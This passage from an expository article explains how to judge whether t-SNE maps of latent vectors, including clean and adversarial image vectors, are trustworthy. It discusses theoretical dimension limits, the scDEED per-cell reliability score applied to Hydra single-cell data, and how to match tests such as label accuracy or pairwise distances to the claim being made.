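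Recovering every relation is much harder still in ordinary Euclidean geometry, where nearly all graphs on n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 666 for 10,000 points. But in a typical graph of this kind, each point is a neighbour of about half the others, whereas t-SNE uses short neighbour lists.

When neighbour lists are short, the proven limit is weak for datasets the size of most maps. With 10,000 points, 30 neighbours each and α = 1, the formula gives a minimum dimension of about 1.6, while a flat page counts as 3 by the paper's measure. The theorem shows that no fixed number of dimensions is enough as datasets grow, but it doesn't rule out a perfect flat map of 10,000 latent vectors. It also covers typical graphs, and real data may have simpler structure.

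Snoeck and colleagues do not establish what share of neighbourhoods a map can preserve when it need not preserve them all. For a particular map, measuring the share of neighbours it keeps is more informative than the theorem. Snoeck and colleagues also distinguish the neighbour relations they study from overall cluster structure, which t-SNE can provably show when the data are clustered well enough.

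### Flagging unreliable points

A single score for a whole map can hide a small region where the map is badly wrong. Xia, Lee and Li (2024) therefore score each cell separately in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*.

scDEED scores each cell by correlating two lists of map distances. The first list covers the half of all cells nearest the cell in the original space, ordered from nearest to farthest in that space. The second covers the half nearest the cell on the map, ordered from nearest to farthest on the map. Suppose a cell's four nearest neighbours in the original space are also its four nearest on the map, at map distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If they are in the same order in both spaces, the score is 1. If their original order gives map distances of 4, 1, 3 and 2, the score is −0.4.

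scDEED sets its score thresholds by shuffling each gene's values among the cells, which destroys the real neighbour relations, and scoring a map of the shuffled data. A cell on the real map is *dubious* if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and *trustworthy* if it is at or above the 95th.

Xia and colleagues applied this method to a published map of 24,985 cells from the freshwater animal Hydra. The method labelled 4.8% of the cells dubious, many of them in small clusters. One type of neuron appeared as two separate groups, one of them dubious, but the groups had almost the same gene activity. When Xia and colleagues chose the perplexity that gave the fewest dubious cells, the two groups merged and the share of dubious cells fell to 0.5%.

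On this improved map, 99.1% of the cells were trustworthy, meaning that their neighbours were in a better order than nearly all random arrangements would give. A cell can meet this standard even if the map didn't keep most of its nearest neighbours. The score also counts half of all the points as each cell's neighbours. On a joint map of 5,000 clean and 5,000 adversarial vectors, an image's adversarial twin would be one of about 5,000 neighbours, so misplacing it would barely change the score.

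*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) examines reliability in terms of continuity. A mapping is continuous if a small enough change in the data always causes only a small change on the map. Without continuity, two nearly identical latent vectors can land far apart, so a gap between them on the map would not be evidence of a gap in the original space.

### Matching the test to the claim

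How good a map is depends on whether we judge it by distances, neighbours or known labels. The right measure depends on the claim someone wants to make from the map.

Label accuracy is the best test of whether a network's classes are separate. As with blurred maps, a researcher needs to compare accuracy on the map with accuracy in the original space. If both are 95%, the map gives a fair impression of which images belong together, but if accuracy is 95% on the map and 70% in the original space, the map makes the classes look more distinct than they are.

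However, label accuracy can be 100% whether two classes nearly touch or lie far apart. Showing that adversarial training moved the classes further apart therefore requires measuring the gaps between them in the original space, for example with the silhouette score.

Chari and Pachter's test is better suited to a claim that clean and adversarial vectors mix. The researcher measures what share of each adversarial vector's neighbours are clean, both on the map and in the original space, and checks whether the two shares agree.

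How far an attack moves the latent vectors is a question of distance, so a map can pass the neighbour and label tests and still mislead about it. Even a high distance correlation for the whole map would be weak support for a claim about this movement, because a joint map of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs, and only 5,000 of them (0.01%) join a clean vector to its adversarial twin.

The test has to use those 5,000 pairs alone. If an attack moves three vectors by 1, 2 and 6 in the original space, and the corresponding gaps on the map are 0.5, 8 and 3, the correlation between the movements and the gaps is zero, even if every point is in the right class. The researcher must measure the movements in the original space to run this test, and might as well report those instead of the gaps on the map.
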